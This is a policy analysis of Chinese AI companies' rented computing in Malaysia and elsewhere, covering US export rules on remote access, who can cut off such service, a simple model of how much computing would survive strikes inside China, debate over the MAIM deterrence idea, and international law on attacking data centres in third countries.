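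Malaysia's position changed quickly. On 10 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking whether chips had left the country. On 18 November Johari said data centre operators should comply with the new US rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

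Malaysia was also waiting for instructions, and asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Once Washington formally stated its requirements, the Malaysian government would notify all 117 approved data centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). After the blacklisting, the government began to prepare a narrower warning that told operators not to host the seven firms, Tan Ai Leng reported. By then DayOne, the operator that leased space to Speedmatrix, was telling its lenders that it was ending the contract.

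Yicai Global, citing one unnamed person in the industry, reported that by the end of November Nvidia had told server makers including Dell and Supermicro that it would temporarily stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It is unclear whether the halt covers American buyers, which the rule exempts. If it does, Nvidia has gone further than BIS required, perhaps because it needs time to determine which customers are exempt.

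Also in November, well before the 90 days were over, Tencent warned that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer. Tencent may have been counting on chips that had not yet arrived, or expecting its suppliers to withdraw. Its inference was unaffected for the time being, which fits a rule that affects new chips before installed ones.

### Who can cut off the service, and how quickly?

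A supplier can stop shipments, a server owner can close accounts, a building operator can end a lease, and a host government can order any of them to act. The ratings below are rough judgements based on how these arrangements work and on the events of November.

| Means | Speed | Reliability | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier stops shipments | Days for new chips, years for installed ones | High for large direct orders, lower for resold chips | Easily, by resuming shipments |
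| Server owner closes accounts | Minutes | High if the owner knows the real customer and wants to comply | Easily, unless another customer has taken the chips |
| Building operator ends a lease | Weeks or months | Moderate, because a tenant that owns its servers can move them | Yes, but slowly |
| Host government orders a cut-off | Days in an emergency, months if it needs a new law | Potentially the highest, if it knows who the tenants are | Yes, at some cost to investors' confidence |

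#### Suppliers

Halting shipments would quickly limit growth because few companies make the best chips and servers, but it would have almost no immediate effect on a cluster that is already running. Liang notes that blacklisted firms may struggle to get spare parts from the United States, though a shortage of parts would degrade a cluster slowly. If, for example, one chip in ten failed each year and the owner could replace none of them, 73 per cent would still work after three years. The owner could also repair some servers with parts from broken ones.

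Suppliers can also set conditions on future sales. Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer. That limit is far looser than the new rule. A partner with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them, more than six times the BIS threshold, to Chinese companies and still complied with Nvidia's limit.

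Nvidia's planned location software should help suppliers find diverted chips. One general way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to respond to a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. This method would do little to prevent remote use, since a chip that a Chinese company rents in Johor is at the location listed in its export papers.

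#### Server owners and building operators

The server owner can act faster than any other party, because closing an account takes minutes and can be done remotely. A careful tenant would lose only a day or two of work, and probably not even that, because the 90-day deadline gives it time to copy everything and perhaps finish a run. Beam's developers pretrained their model in 22 days, so a company could complete four similar runs, one after another, between the rule taking effect and the deadline.

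An American owner such as Oracle would find it hard to ignore a US order, because most of its business is within reach of US law. A foreign owner has to weigh its Chinese revenue against its access to future chips. If Tencent's Japanese supplier closed Tencent's accounts without a government order, it would lose the main customer for its first Blackwell chips, and Tencent might sue. The supplier might still accept those losses if it wanted to buy the next generation of chips.

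Building operators are slower to cut off computing. DayOne told lenders within days of the blacklisting that a contract was ending, but that notice does not switch off the machines. If Speedmatrix owns the servers, it can look for another building in Malaysia, though it would need an export permit to take them abroad.

Lenders can put pressure on operators that need no new chips and so would not be affected by a halt to shipments. Yicai Global reports that a company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese customers recently sought to extend its loans. Its lenders delayed the extension, saying they had to carry out checks. "The moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you," an executive at a Malaysian investment bank told Teoh.

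#### Host governments

A host government has authority over the building, the people who work there and usually the companies that own the machines. It could order a server owner to close one customer's accounts without affecting anyone else. But Malaysian law does not require data centres to disclose their end users, so Malaysia's government might not know which customer to name.

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country, in order to curb smuggling. The rule discourages diversion to China by anyone who obeys or fears Malaysian customs, but it doesn't stop a customer in Beijing from using rented chips in Johor. It may slightly preserve the share of Chinese AI computing located abroad, by keeping in Malaysia some chips that would otherwise go to China.

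A law that Malaysia began to consider in November would go further by letting the government monitor what data centres do, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). With it, Malaysia could find and cut off a particular Chinese tenant much faster. But the law might take months or years to pass, and the government could use what it learned to protect the business as well as to restrict it.

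Each of these measures can be reversed, unlike the destruction of a data centre, so a government can try them early, while it is still unsure how dangerous a rival's AI programme is. But a tenant that has lost an account may get it back when the pressure eases.

Not every state could cut off this computing on its own without force. The United States controls the licences, and many of the companies involved want to keep doing business with it. Another government that worried about Chinese AI would have to persuade Washington or the host country to act.

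### Would a cut-off hold?

#### Enforcement and hidden tenants

BIS has been slow to act against suspicious buyers. One of its officials saw Nvidia equipment still in boxes at Megaspeed's Malaysian site in September 2024. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, Liang reports, but BIS blacklisted it only in November 2026, more than two years after the visit. Governments did not cooperate well in the meantime. Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in its investigation, and Malaysia's prime minister said neither country had made a formal request.

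The rule partly addresses this problem. Exporters and data centres must now check who owns their customers before a transaction, instead of leaving investigators to work it out afterwards. The country licences should also let BIS see large orders from non-American buyers in the five countries before the chips leave. This would have helped with Speedmatrix, which received more than 200 shipments in a year. It will help less if BIS has too few staff to examine the applications, or if applicants lie convincingly.

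The real customer is harder to identify than the buyer. Teoh cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, but these are guesses. Unlike the older rules, the new rule covers the customer as well as the buyer, even if the customer gets access indirectly. If Megaspeed had applied for a licence in 2024, BIS could have asked why an Alibaba subsidiary held a claim on Speedmatrix's equipment. A smaller customer behind two or three shell companies would be much harder to detect.

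BIS also says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, require more licences for chips or lower those countries' status in the US export system, and it may blacklist foreign companies that take part. These threats could make host governments more helpful, but also less willing to admit that they have found a hidden Chinese tenant.

#### The dispute over past deployments

BIS calls its new control a "logical extension of existing controls", but Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier remote access are contestable. Wiley Rein's summary helps to explain why. BIS confirmed its 2009 opinion on cloud computing in 2014, and the firm says that US export controls did not stop data centres from offering such access before November 2026. An operator that relied on BIS's opinion would have a good argument against being punished for offering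 access before that date.

The dispute may matter more for fines than for cutting off services. BIS can refuse an operator a licence for new chips without proving that an old contract was illegal. But uncertainty about whether past contracts were legal could discourage an operator from applying, because an application would reveal what it has been doing. Some operators may prefer to end a contract quietly before February, and others to keep it and say nothing.

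Congress could give BIS firmer authority through the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use, through the internet or the cloud, of any item subject to US export rules. BIS could then act against the service without having to identify a transfer of chips, which would be most useful against existing clusters.

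Lawyers and policy analysts describe the bill's scope differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says that it concerns computing hosted in the United States. If so, it would add little in Southeast Asia, whereas Latham & Watkins' description would include American chips in a Malaysian data centre. Providers would probably have to check customers and keep records for each transaction (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, but had not passed the bill by August. If it doesn't do so before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

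#### What host countries stand to lose

Malaysia has much to lose if Chinese demand disappears. Data centres and cloud computing attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. Teoh reports that data centres alone accounted for 43.9 per cent of all approved investment in the first half of the year, compared with 0.4 per cent in 2021. An AI chip specialist told Yicai Global that if the region stopped serving China, it could not use all the computing left over. Owners of idle chips would have a strong reason to look for Chinese customers again, through intermediaries if necessary.

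The same investment makes Malaysia dependent on American chips. The bank executive who spoke to Teoh pointed out that strong demand doesn't help a data centre that can't import chips. This is probably the main reason that, within two days of BIS filing the rule, Johari told operators to comply. Malaysia also has American customers, whose projects can continue under the exemption for US-headquartered buyers, so it can lose some Chinese business and still keep the industry.

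But Malaysia's cooperation so far has mostly involved future shipments and a handful of blacklisted firms. Closing a large, lawful data centre that employs Malaysians and serves ByteDance would be a bigger step. China has also said it opposes pressure on other countries to restrict cooperation with it. In wartime, a host government would also have to consider a neutral state's legal duties.

#### A possible bargain with Beijing

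Washington could also drop the rule, or enforce it less strictly, in return for something else. It has already let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China, and agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, in return for a share of the proceeds. It has also negotiated over export controls with Beijing. As part of a trade truce in autumn 2025, the United States suspended for a year a BIS rule that had extended blacklist restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies.

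The way BIS made the November 2026 rule leaves room for another bargain. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy, directed and wrote it. The Treasury had led the American side in the 2025 trade talks. BIS also decides on licences case by case, so it could relax the policy by approving more applications, without changing the rule.

BIS says the rule protects national security. Its text links remote access with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and military intelligence, which would make the rule awkward to give up in negotiations. However, the government gave similar reasons for restricting the H20 but allowed sales again within months. A Chinese company deciding whether to break a foreign contract might reasonably wait to see whether the government relaxes this rule too.

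### Where would the demand go?

The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips they want. If remote access becomes harder, they will probably turn to the next easiest source of computing power.

Chinese companies could try renting in other countries, but the provision about Chinese customers applies worldwide, so moving a large contract from Malaysia to Europe or the Gulf would not avoid the need for a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores country licences for a group of countries that includes the Gulf states. BIS might have fewer chances to question a buyer in Europe, because suppliers do not need a country licence for large orders in most of the region. Moonshot was already looking for clusters of 8,000 or more chips there in November. Washington can add countries to the list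 of five, but each addition also burdens customers who have nothing to do with China.

Data centres in Southeast Asia could instead install Chinese chips. Chen Jingwei, a data centre specialist interviewed by Yicai Global, expects operators to look for customers outside China or adopt other hardware, including Chinese AI chips. Chen says those chips still need time to mature. Switching to them would keep some Chinese computing abroad but remove much of Washington's influence over it, since an operator that no longer needs Nvidia would be less vulnerable to losing its supply. The host government would then be the main authority able to cut off the service.

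More of the demand may return to China. The industry source who described Nvidia's shipping halt expects Chinese companies to build new data centres with domestic servers in 2027, even if that means slower progress and lower returns. They also have a legal source of better chips, since BIS now considers some sales to China case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have. A Chinese company that loses a cluster in Johor could replace part of it with H200s in Shanghai, if both governments approve.

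Smuggling is the remaining option for Chinese companies. They had less reason to pay a smuggler's price or risk prosecution when renting was easy and apparently lawful. The country licences should make it harder to buy large numbers of chips in Southeast Asia and send them on, but higher demand would make smuggling more profitable. Some of the servers that Chinese companies no longer rent could end up being smuggled too.

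Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies' rented computing abroad to grow from 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2027, while computing inside China grew to 6 million. That would have put 32 per cent of the 8.8 million total abroad. If the rule stopped all growth abroad but left existing services alone, and nothing replaced the lost growth, Chinese companies would have 7 million H100 equivalents in 2027, about a fifth less than forecast, with 14 per cent abroad. If they replaced all the lost growth inside China, through domestic chips, legal imports and smuggling, they would have the full 8.8 million, with 11 per cent abroad. More of their computing would then be in China, where neither an American licence rule nor a Malaysian order could switch it off.

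## If force were used only inside China, what would the computing abroad preserve?

Chinese companies would keep whatever computing they could still reach abroad, and after a heavy attack on data centres in China that might be most of what they had left. The Institute for Progress estimates that 23 per cent of their AI computing is abroad. If an attack disabled nine-tenths of the AI computing in China, the companies would still have about 31 per cent of what they had before. If the United States or the host countries cut off access to the computing abroad at the same time, they would have about 8 per cent.

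### Proposals to deter a rival by threatening sabotage

The best-known proposal for using force against a rival's AI effort is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about AI that would be vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if a state saw a rival about to gain sole control of such a system, it would sabotage the rival's project. It could do so by covertly interfering with a training run, by physically damaging data centres, or by something in between. If every state expected this, none would try for a monopoly. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

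MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this tendency into stable deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that a "Threat of Sabotage" regime might arise by default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could sabotage it.

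Critics doubt both conditions. Mazarr, one of the three RAND researchers who examined the idea in 2025, argues in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one side complete dominance. A policy of attacking at the critical moment would then leave both sides nervously watching each other for a moment that might never come.

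The main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is the difficulty of observation. Computing abroad adds to this difficulty, because a government could watch every large data centre in China and still miss a training run in Johor that a Chinese company had arranged through an intermediary.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to mutual deterrence, because it would slow both sides down. But the paper warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage infeasible. Deterrence would then depend only on the threat of missile attack, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable.

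By 2026, RAND researchers were proposing alternatives. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, and the United States to disperse, hide and protect its own computing so that it is harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience, and new defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A government that followed their advice would have less reason to care how much Chinese computing would survive an attack, because it would not be trying to stop China's progress.

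Most of this debate assumes that a rival's computing is on its own territory. Mazarr makes this explicit with the phrase "the other's homeland". Neither the summary nor the deterrence chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* covers computing that a rival uses in third countries.

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, came closer to the issue in a 2023 article for Time magazine. He called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" in a country outside the agreement, according to *Refining MAIM* by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. The article's target is a country that breaks the moratorium, although "a country outside the agreement" could mean any non-member. Malaysia has broken no agreement by letting a local firm rent out servers.

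Writers have paid more attention to American computing abroad than to Chinese computing abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines which AI infrastructure and which kinds of work can safely go to which countries. The danger is already real, since Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, according to Balents's *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (2026).

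### A model of the surviving share

A short formula shows how the foreign share affects what an attack would leave. Let *f* be the foreign share, *d* the fraction of the computing in China that an attack disables, and *g* the fraction of the computing abroad that Chinese companies lose because someone cuts them off. The surviving share is then:

surviving share = *f*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *d*)

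The first term is what remains abroad and the second is what remains in China. With *f* at 0.23, *d* at 0.9 and *g* at 0, the foreign part is 0.23 and the domestic part is 0.77 × 0.1, or 0.077. They add up to 0.307, or about 31 per cent. A job that needed all the computing for 100 days would then take 100 ÷ 0.307, or about 326 days.

| Case | *f* | *d* | *g* | Surviving share | Time for a 100-day job |
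|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force inside China only | 0.23 | 0.9 | 0 | 31% | 326 days |
| Force inside China, and all foreign access cut off | 0.23 | 0.9 | 1 | 8% | 1,299 days |
| Foreign access cut off, no force | 0.23 | 0 | 1 | 77% | 130 days |
| Less effective force inside China | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 163 days |
| Force inside China, with ChinaTalk's foreign share | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0 | 42% | 236 days |
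| Force inside China, with no computing abroad | 0 | 0.9 | – | 10% | 1,000 days |

Researchers have tried to estimate *f*, but *d* and *g* are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works. Disabling 90 per cent of the computing in China would be extremely hard. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 1,000 data centres there, belonging to over 60 operators. Many of the centres do little AI work, but an attacker would have to know which ones mattered. Mazarr doubts that a conventional attack on that scale is possible.

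The foreign share matters most if the attack is very effective. Three-quarters of the surviving computing is abroad when *d* is 0.9, but only 37 per cent is when *d* is 0.5, in which case Chinese companies would depend mainly on what was left at home. However effective the attack, the surviving share cannot fall below *f* unless someone also acts against the computing abroad.

Only some countries might cut off access. About two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. If the governments there closed their data centres to Chinese customers while other countries kept theirs open, *g* would be roughly 0.67. With *d* at 0.9, about 15 per cent would survive, and the 100-day job would take about 650 days.

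### What the model leaves out

#### Chip quality

The estimates of *f* measure computing by the chips' peak speed, so a slow chip already counts for less than a fast one. But chips seldom reach their peak speed, and Chinese chips also need more engineering work. Practitioners at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Graylin concludes that training frontier models still relies largely on Blackwell-class hardware that Chinese companies access through partners abroad.

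Suppose that a given amount of computing in China is only half as useful for training as the same amount abroad. The foreign share of useful training capacity would then be 37 per cent instead of 23. An attack that disabled 90 per cent of the capacity in China would leave 44 per cent of the total, and the 100-day job would take 229 days. Cutting off all the computing abroad without using force would also do more harm, leaving 63 per cent of the total instead of 77. The true ratio is probably closer to one than to a half, since China also has many Nvidia chips at home.

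The adjustment goes the other way for inference because China has many H20 chips. An attack inside China would disable more of the country's capacity to serve users than the formula implies.

#### Scattered sites

The 100-day job in the model needs all the computing that Chinese companies can use. No real training run is anywhere near that size, and the surviving chips probably could not handle one that large, because they would be spread across buildings in several countries.

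Training a model across distant sites is difficult because the chips must exchange so much data. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, a full set of adjustments takes up 2 terabytes. Sending that between two sites at 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes, while a training step inside one well-built cluster might take ten seconds. Engineers can let each site work alone for hundreds of steps before combining the results, though this may make the training less efficient. If the sites exchanged data every 500 steps, the transfers would add about a third to the training time.

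China plans to link its scattered data centres through a national computing network, which Li (2026) reports is in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 (*China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). The network could help a company that lost a site find free chips elsewhere, but sending a whole job to another data centre is much easier than dividing one job among several.

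A frontier training run may not need several sites, since Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on one cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips. If that cluster survived an attack, a similar run there would take no longer than before, but Chinese companies as a whole would have far less computing for experiments, rival projects and ordinary users. The formula therefore measures the damage to the industry better than the delay to one model.

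#### Giving the survivors to one project

A government that had just suffered such an attack would probably move surviving chips from video apps and shopping assistants to its leading AI project. Suppose that this project had 10 per cent of the total before the attack, and that the government then gave it half of everything that survived. The project would have about 15 per cent of the old total if the foreign computing were intact, half as much again as before, but only about 4 per cent if the foreign computing were cut off.

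In this example, the computing abroad determines whether the attack slows the project at all. China could also interrupt plenty of other work to free up computing for the project. Stan (2026) reports in *China's AI industry is moving from models to agents* that state-owned China Telecom expects inference to make up 80 per cent of the country's computing market by 2029.

But clusters built for inference may have slow links between chips, and taking them over would shut down services that people and businesses use. Abroad, Beijing could tell Alibaba what to run on rented servers but could not stop the servers' owner from closing the account once the owner realised what was happening.

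#### Better algorithms and new chips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a longer delay gives them more time to reduce the work that remains. Suppose the computing needed for the rest of a job halves every year. The job that would have taken 326 days would then take about 254. If the foreign computing were gone too, it would take about 655 days instead of 1,299. Improvements therefore reduce the value of a very destructive attack more than that of a moderate one.

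An attack would also slow the improvements themselves, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. It would not slow research published in other countries, which Chinese developers could still read.

China would also get new chips after an attack. Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress expected computing inside China to grow by 2.4 million H100 equivalents in 2027. An attack that disabled 90 per cent of the 3.6 million there in 2026 would remove about 3.2 million, so a year of growth at that rate would replace three-quarters of the loss. That rate is optimistic for a country at war, which might lose its imports and some of its factories. Still, the surviving share applies only immediately after an attack, and an attacker who wanted a delay of several years would have to keep attacking.

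### The computing abroad as a reserve

On one reading of these figures, the foreign computing is a reserve, which weakens the case for using force. An attacker would start a war with a nuclear power and still leave it with nearly a third of its computing, including many of its best chips. MIRI points out that proposals of this kind assume successful interdiction can forestall the development of AI smarter than humans. If Chinese engineers could resume a training run in another country from a saved copy, the attack would have delayed that run by a few weeks or months.

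Mazarr's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. Mazarr argues that the Cold War did not turn into open war because each side could retaliate after a first strike, so neither gained by striking first. Dispersed computing could similarly make an attack on AI less worthwhile. Chinese companies have already dispersed some of their computing, though they did so to get better chips.

Computing abroad would protect some companies more than others. Moonshot has warned that losing its overseas computing could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year, according to the Reuters story *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). If release times depend mainly on computing, this doubling suggests that about half of the computing Moonshot uses to develop its releases is abroad. An attack that disabled 90 per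 cent of its computing in China would then leave it with about 55 per cent of that computing. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek trained its models in China. If it still does, the same attack would leave it with about 10 per cent.

The best objection is that China does not control this reserve. Chinese companies mostly rent their computing abroad from foreign firms, whereas a navy commands its own submarines. In a war between the United States and China, an American cloud company would have to stop serving Chinese customers almost at once, and a Malaysian one would risk severe penalties if it kept serving them. In that case, the assumption that *g* is 0 is hardly believable.

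Continued Chinese access to data centres abroad is more plausible if the attacker is a state other than the United States and Washington stays out of the war. The attacker would have no power over American licences, and the data centres' owners might see no reason to give up a paying customer.

A reserve abroad could also widen a war. An attacker that had disabled most of the computing in China might attack data centres in Johor too if it saw frontier work continuing there. So the computing abroad may discourage an attack on China but put the host countries in more danger if China is attacked anyway.

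### The computing abroad as a hostage

The United States can cut off much of China's computing abroad without attacking anyone. That can make the computing look like what deterrence theory calls a hostage, something valuable that one side leaves where the other can harm it, which gives its owner a reason to behave. But in the model, losing all of it adds only 30 days to a 100-day job.

Some developers would lose much more than that average. If Moonshot's warning is accurate, a cut-off would at least double its release times. AsiaOne also reports that another Chinese start-up, Z.AI, has already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model because of the November rule. Tencent's Martin Lau said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." A government could therefore slow China's frontier developers considerably with a measure that it can reverse and that kills nobody.

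Washington has now used some of this leverage. The threat to cut off computing is useful only while China believes that good behaviour will protect its access, and the November rule restricted Chinese companies' access without offering to restore it in return for anything. BIS can still bargain with licences, which it could approve case by case. But Chinese companies have begun planning to do without the computing, and each chip they replace at home reduces what Washington can threaten to take away.

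An American rule meant to slow China without force could slightly strengthen the argument for force later. If all the demand abroad stopped growing and moved to China as a result, the foreign share of Chinese computing in 2027 would be about 11 per cent. Cutting off everything abroad would then leave 89 per cent of Chinese computing instead of 77, which would weaken the peaceful option. Force would look more effective on paper, because disabling 90 per cent of the computing in China would leave 20 per cent of the total instead of 31.

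The strongest reason to doubt that the computing abroad serves as a hostage is that the threat to it may never have been enough to change Beijing's behaviour. A government that believed its survival depended on advanced AI would not give it up to save a quarter of its computing. The threat is more likely to work in smaller disputes, such as one over whether a company may train a particular model. It is also available mainly to Washington, since a state without influence over the chips' owners could not make it.

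### A share that could shrink before a crisis

Building any strategy on the foreign share may also be a mistake, because that share could be very different by the time of a crisis. The companies that matter most are already changing their plans. According to AsiaOne, Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting part of their spending.

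If relations worsened over several months, Chinese companies would also have time to bring home everything except the computing itself.

That exception is the main weakness of this reading. A company that brings its files home still can't bring the 15,000 Blackwell chips that belong to a Japanese firm. Chinese factories can't make enough substitutes because, according to AsiaOne's sources, domestic production can't keep pace with demand. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers, and limits on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, make it hard to expand output.

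According to three of the sources, total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies is likely to slow. Alibaba may also lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity. If the share of computing abroad falls because companies have lost chips there and replaced few of them at home, the loss matters a great deal to China's progress, even though it leaves less computing to fight over.

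The share could also rise again if Washington approved licences as part of a trade deal, or if Chinese companies filled data centres in Southeast Asia with Chinese chips. A government that planned on today's figure could find it too high or too low, and would most likely discover the error during a crisis, when Chinese companies were moving their work and hiding what they could.

### How it looks from Beijing

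Chinese companies moved computing abroad to get chips that Chinese policy had helped make unavailable at home. Beijing does not appear to have planned the move as insurance against an attack. In September 2025 China's internet regulator ordered large internet companies to stop buying Nvidia processors, citing concerns about their vulnerability. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, connects the order to a plan for complete control over the country's computing infrastructure by 2027. Lee, in *Chinese AI giants bypass US chip curbs with Southeast Asian compute hubs*, attributes the move abroad to both Beijing's orders and Washington's controls.

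The Chinese government nonetheless defends its companies' right to use foreign data centres. After BIS issued the November rule, the foreign ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern what happens in other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The government can want its companies to use the best chips available abroad for now and still want them to stop depending on those chips.

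Rented American chips would look like a poor wartime reserve to a Chinese planner, because China would be most likely to lose access to them in a war with the United States, when it would need them most. No foreign company could switch off computing inside China, but an attack could reach it. Which danger Beijing considers greater probably depends on how likely it thinks an attack is. The November rule has shown that a cut-off is a real possibility, while a large attack on Chinese data centres is still only an idea in think-tank papers.

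Chinese officials may not be planning for such an attack. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work", and see it as one long-term goal among several. Mazarr notes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the most capable model. People who think this way have little reason to expect a rival to start a war over one training run, and would choose where to put computing based mainly on cost and access to chips and customers.

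Foreign customers are a growing reason for Chinese developers to keep computing abroad. According to Graylin, text-based AI services earn little in China, so these developers increasingly depend on foreign users. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Alibaba warned in November that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres around the world. Even if every frontier training run moved back to China, some Chinese computing would remain near foreign users.

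Beijing may also want to keep its best models at home. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after earlier meetings with companies about restricting overseas access to the most capable ones. Laboratory leaders told Graylin they had felt no government pressure to close their models, so officials may not have agreed on a policy. If the controls also covered a company's own use of a model on foreign servers, they could stop the company from training its strongest systems in Malaysia even when Washington allowed it.

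If China wanted a computing reserve abroad, Chinese chips in Chinese-owned data centres would serve it better, because Washington could not easily switch them off. But China would need to produce enough chips to spare some for other countries, which it cannot do yet. If the host government refused to close such a site, an attacker determined to stop the work would have to use force on the host's territory.

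## When would international law allow an attack on a data centre in a third country?

International law would almost never allow such an attack in peacetime. A state would break the UN Charter if it bombed a data centre in Malaysia, or physically wrecked the machines with a cyber operation, to stop a Chinese company from training a model there. During a war between the United States and China, some lawyers would accept an attack if the Chinese armed forces were using the data centre and the host government had failed to stop them, but others would still call it unlawful.

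An attack would have to satisfy two bodies of law. The first governs whether a state may use force on another state's territory at all. The second, the law of armed conflict, governs what it may attack once fighting has begun. Even if a data centre were a legitimate military target, that alone would not justify attacking it in a country outside the war.

### In peacetime

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force, or threaten to use it, against another state's territory or political independence. *Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks, 2012) lists three situations in which a state may nonetheless use force on another's territory. Either the UN Security Council has authorised it, the other state has consented (at least in some circumstances), or the attacker is acting in self-defence. China could veto an authorisation. A host state would seldom consent, because a Malaysian government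 willing to let a foreign air force bomb a data centre could instead order the server owner to close the Chinese customer's account.

That leaves self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter allows in response to an "armed attack". Deeks reports that most states and scholars would also allow it against an imminent attack, though they disagree about what "imminent" means. Others think the attack must already have happened. On either view, force must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work, and proportional, meaning no greater than needed to defeat the attack and prevent foreseeable further ones.

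The classic case on imminence involved private property in a country that was not part of the conflict. In 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada were using a steamer, the *Caroline*, to cross the Niagara River from the American side. British troops burned the ship, and the United States objected. Lawyers still use a test from the diplomatic letters that followed, which requires the need to act to be so urgent that it leaves "no moment for deliberation".

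A training run leaves weeks or months to deliberate. It injures nobody, and the finished model might never serve a military purpose. An attack on the data centre would therefore be preventive, and most international lawyers consider preventive attacks unlawful.

Defenders of a wider right reply that the old test was suited to a time when armies moved slowly. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the US government argued for adapting the idea of an imminent threat to modern weapons and enemies. For AI, the argument would be that a state that waited might have no chance to defend itself against a rival's superintelligence. But any state could use this reasoning to justify attacking any technology it feared, based on its own forecast. If Mazarr is right that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, those forecasts would often be wrong.

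#### The Osirak precedent

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) quoted Article 2(4) and strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The Council adopted it by 15 votes to none, with both the United States and China in favour.

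The Security Council condemned Israel's strike on Iraq even though Israel had not tried to take territory or overthrow Iraq's government. That weakens the argument an attacker might make that a limited strike on one building does not threaten a country's "territorial integrity or political independence".

An attack on a data centre in Johor would be harder to justify than Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor. Iraq owned the reactor and was the country Israel feared, whereas Malaysia would be a bystander. A reactor can also be linked to a particular kind of weapon more easily than a cluster of chips, which might train a military system one month and a shopping assistant the next.

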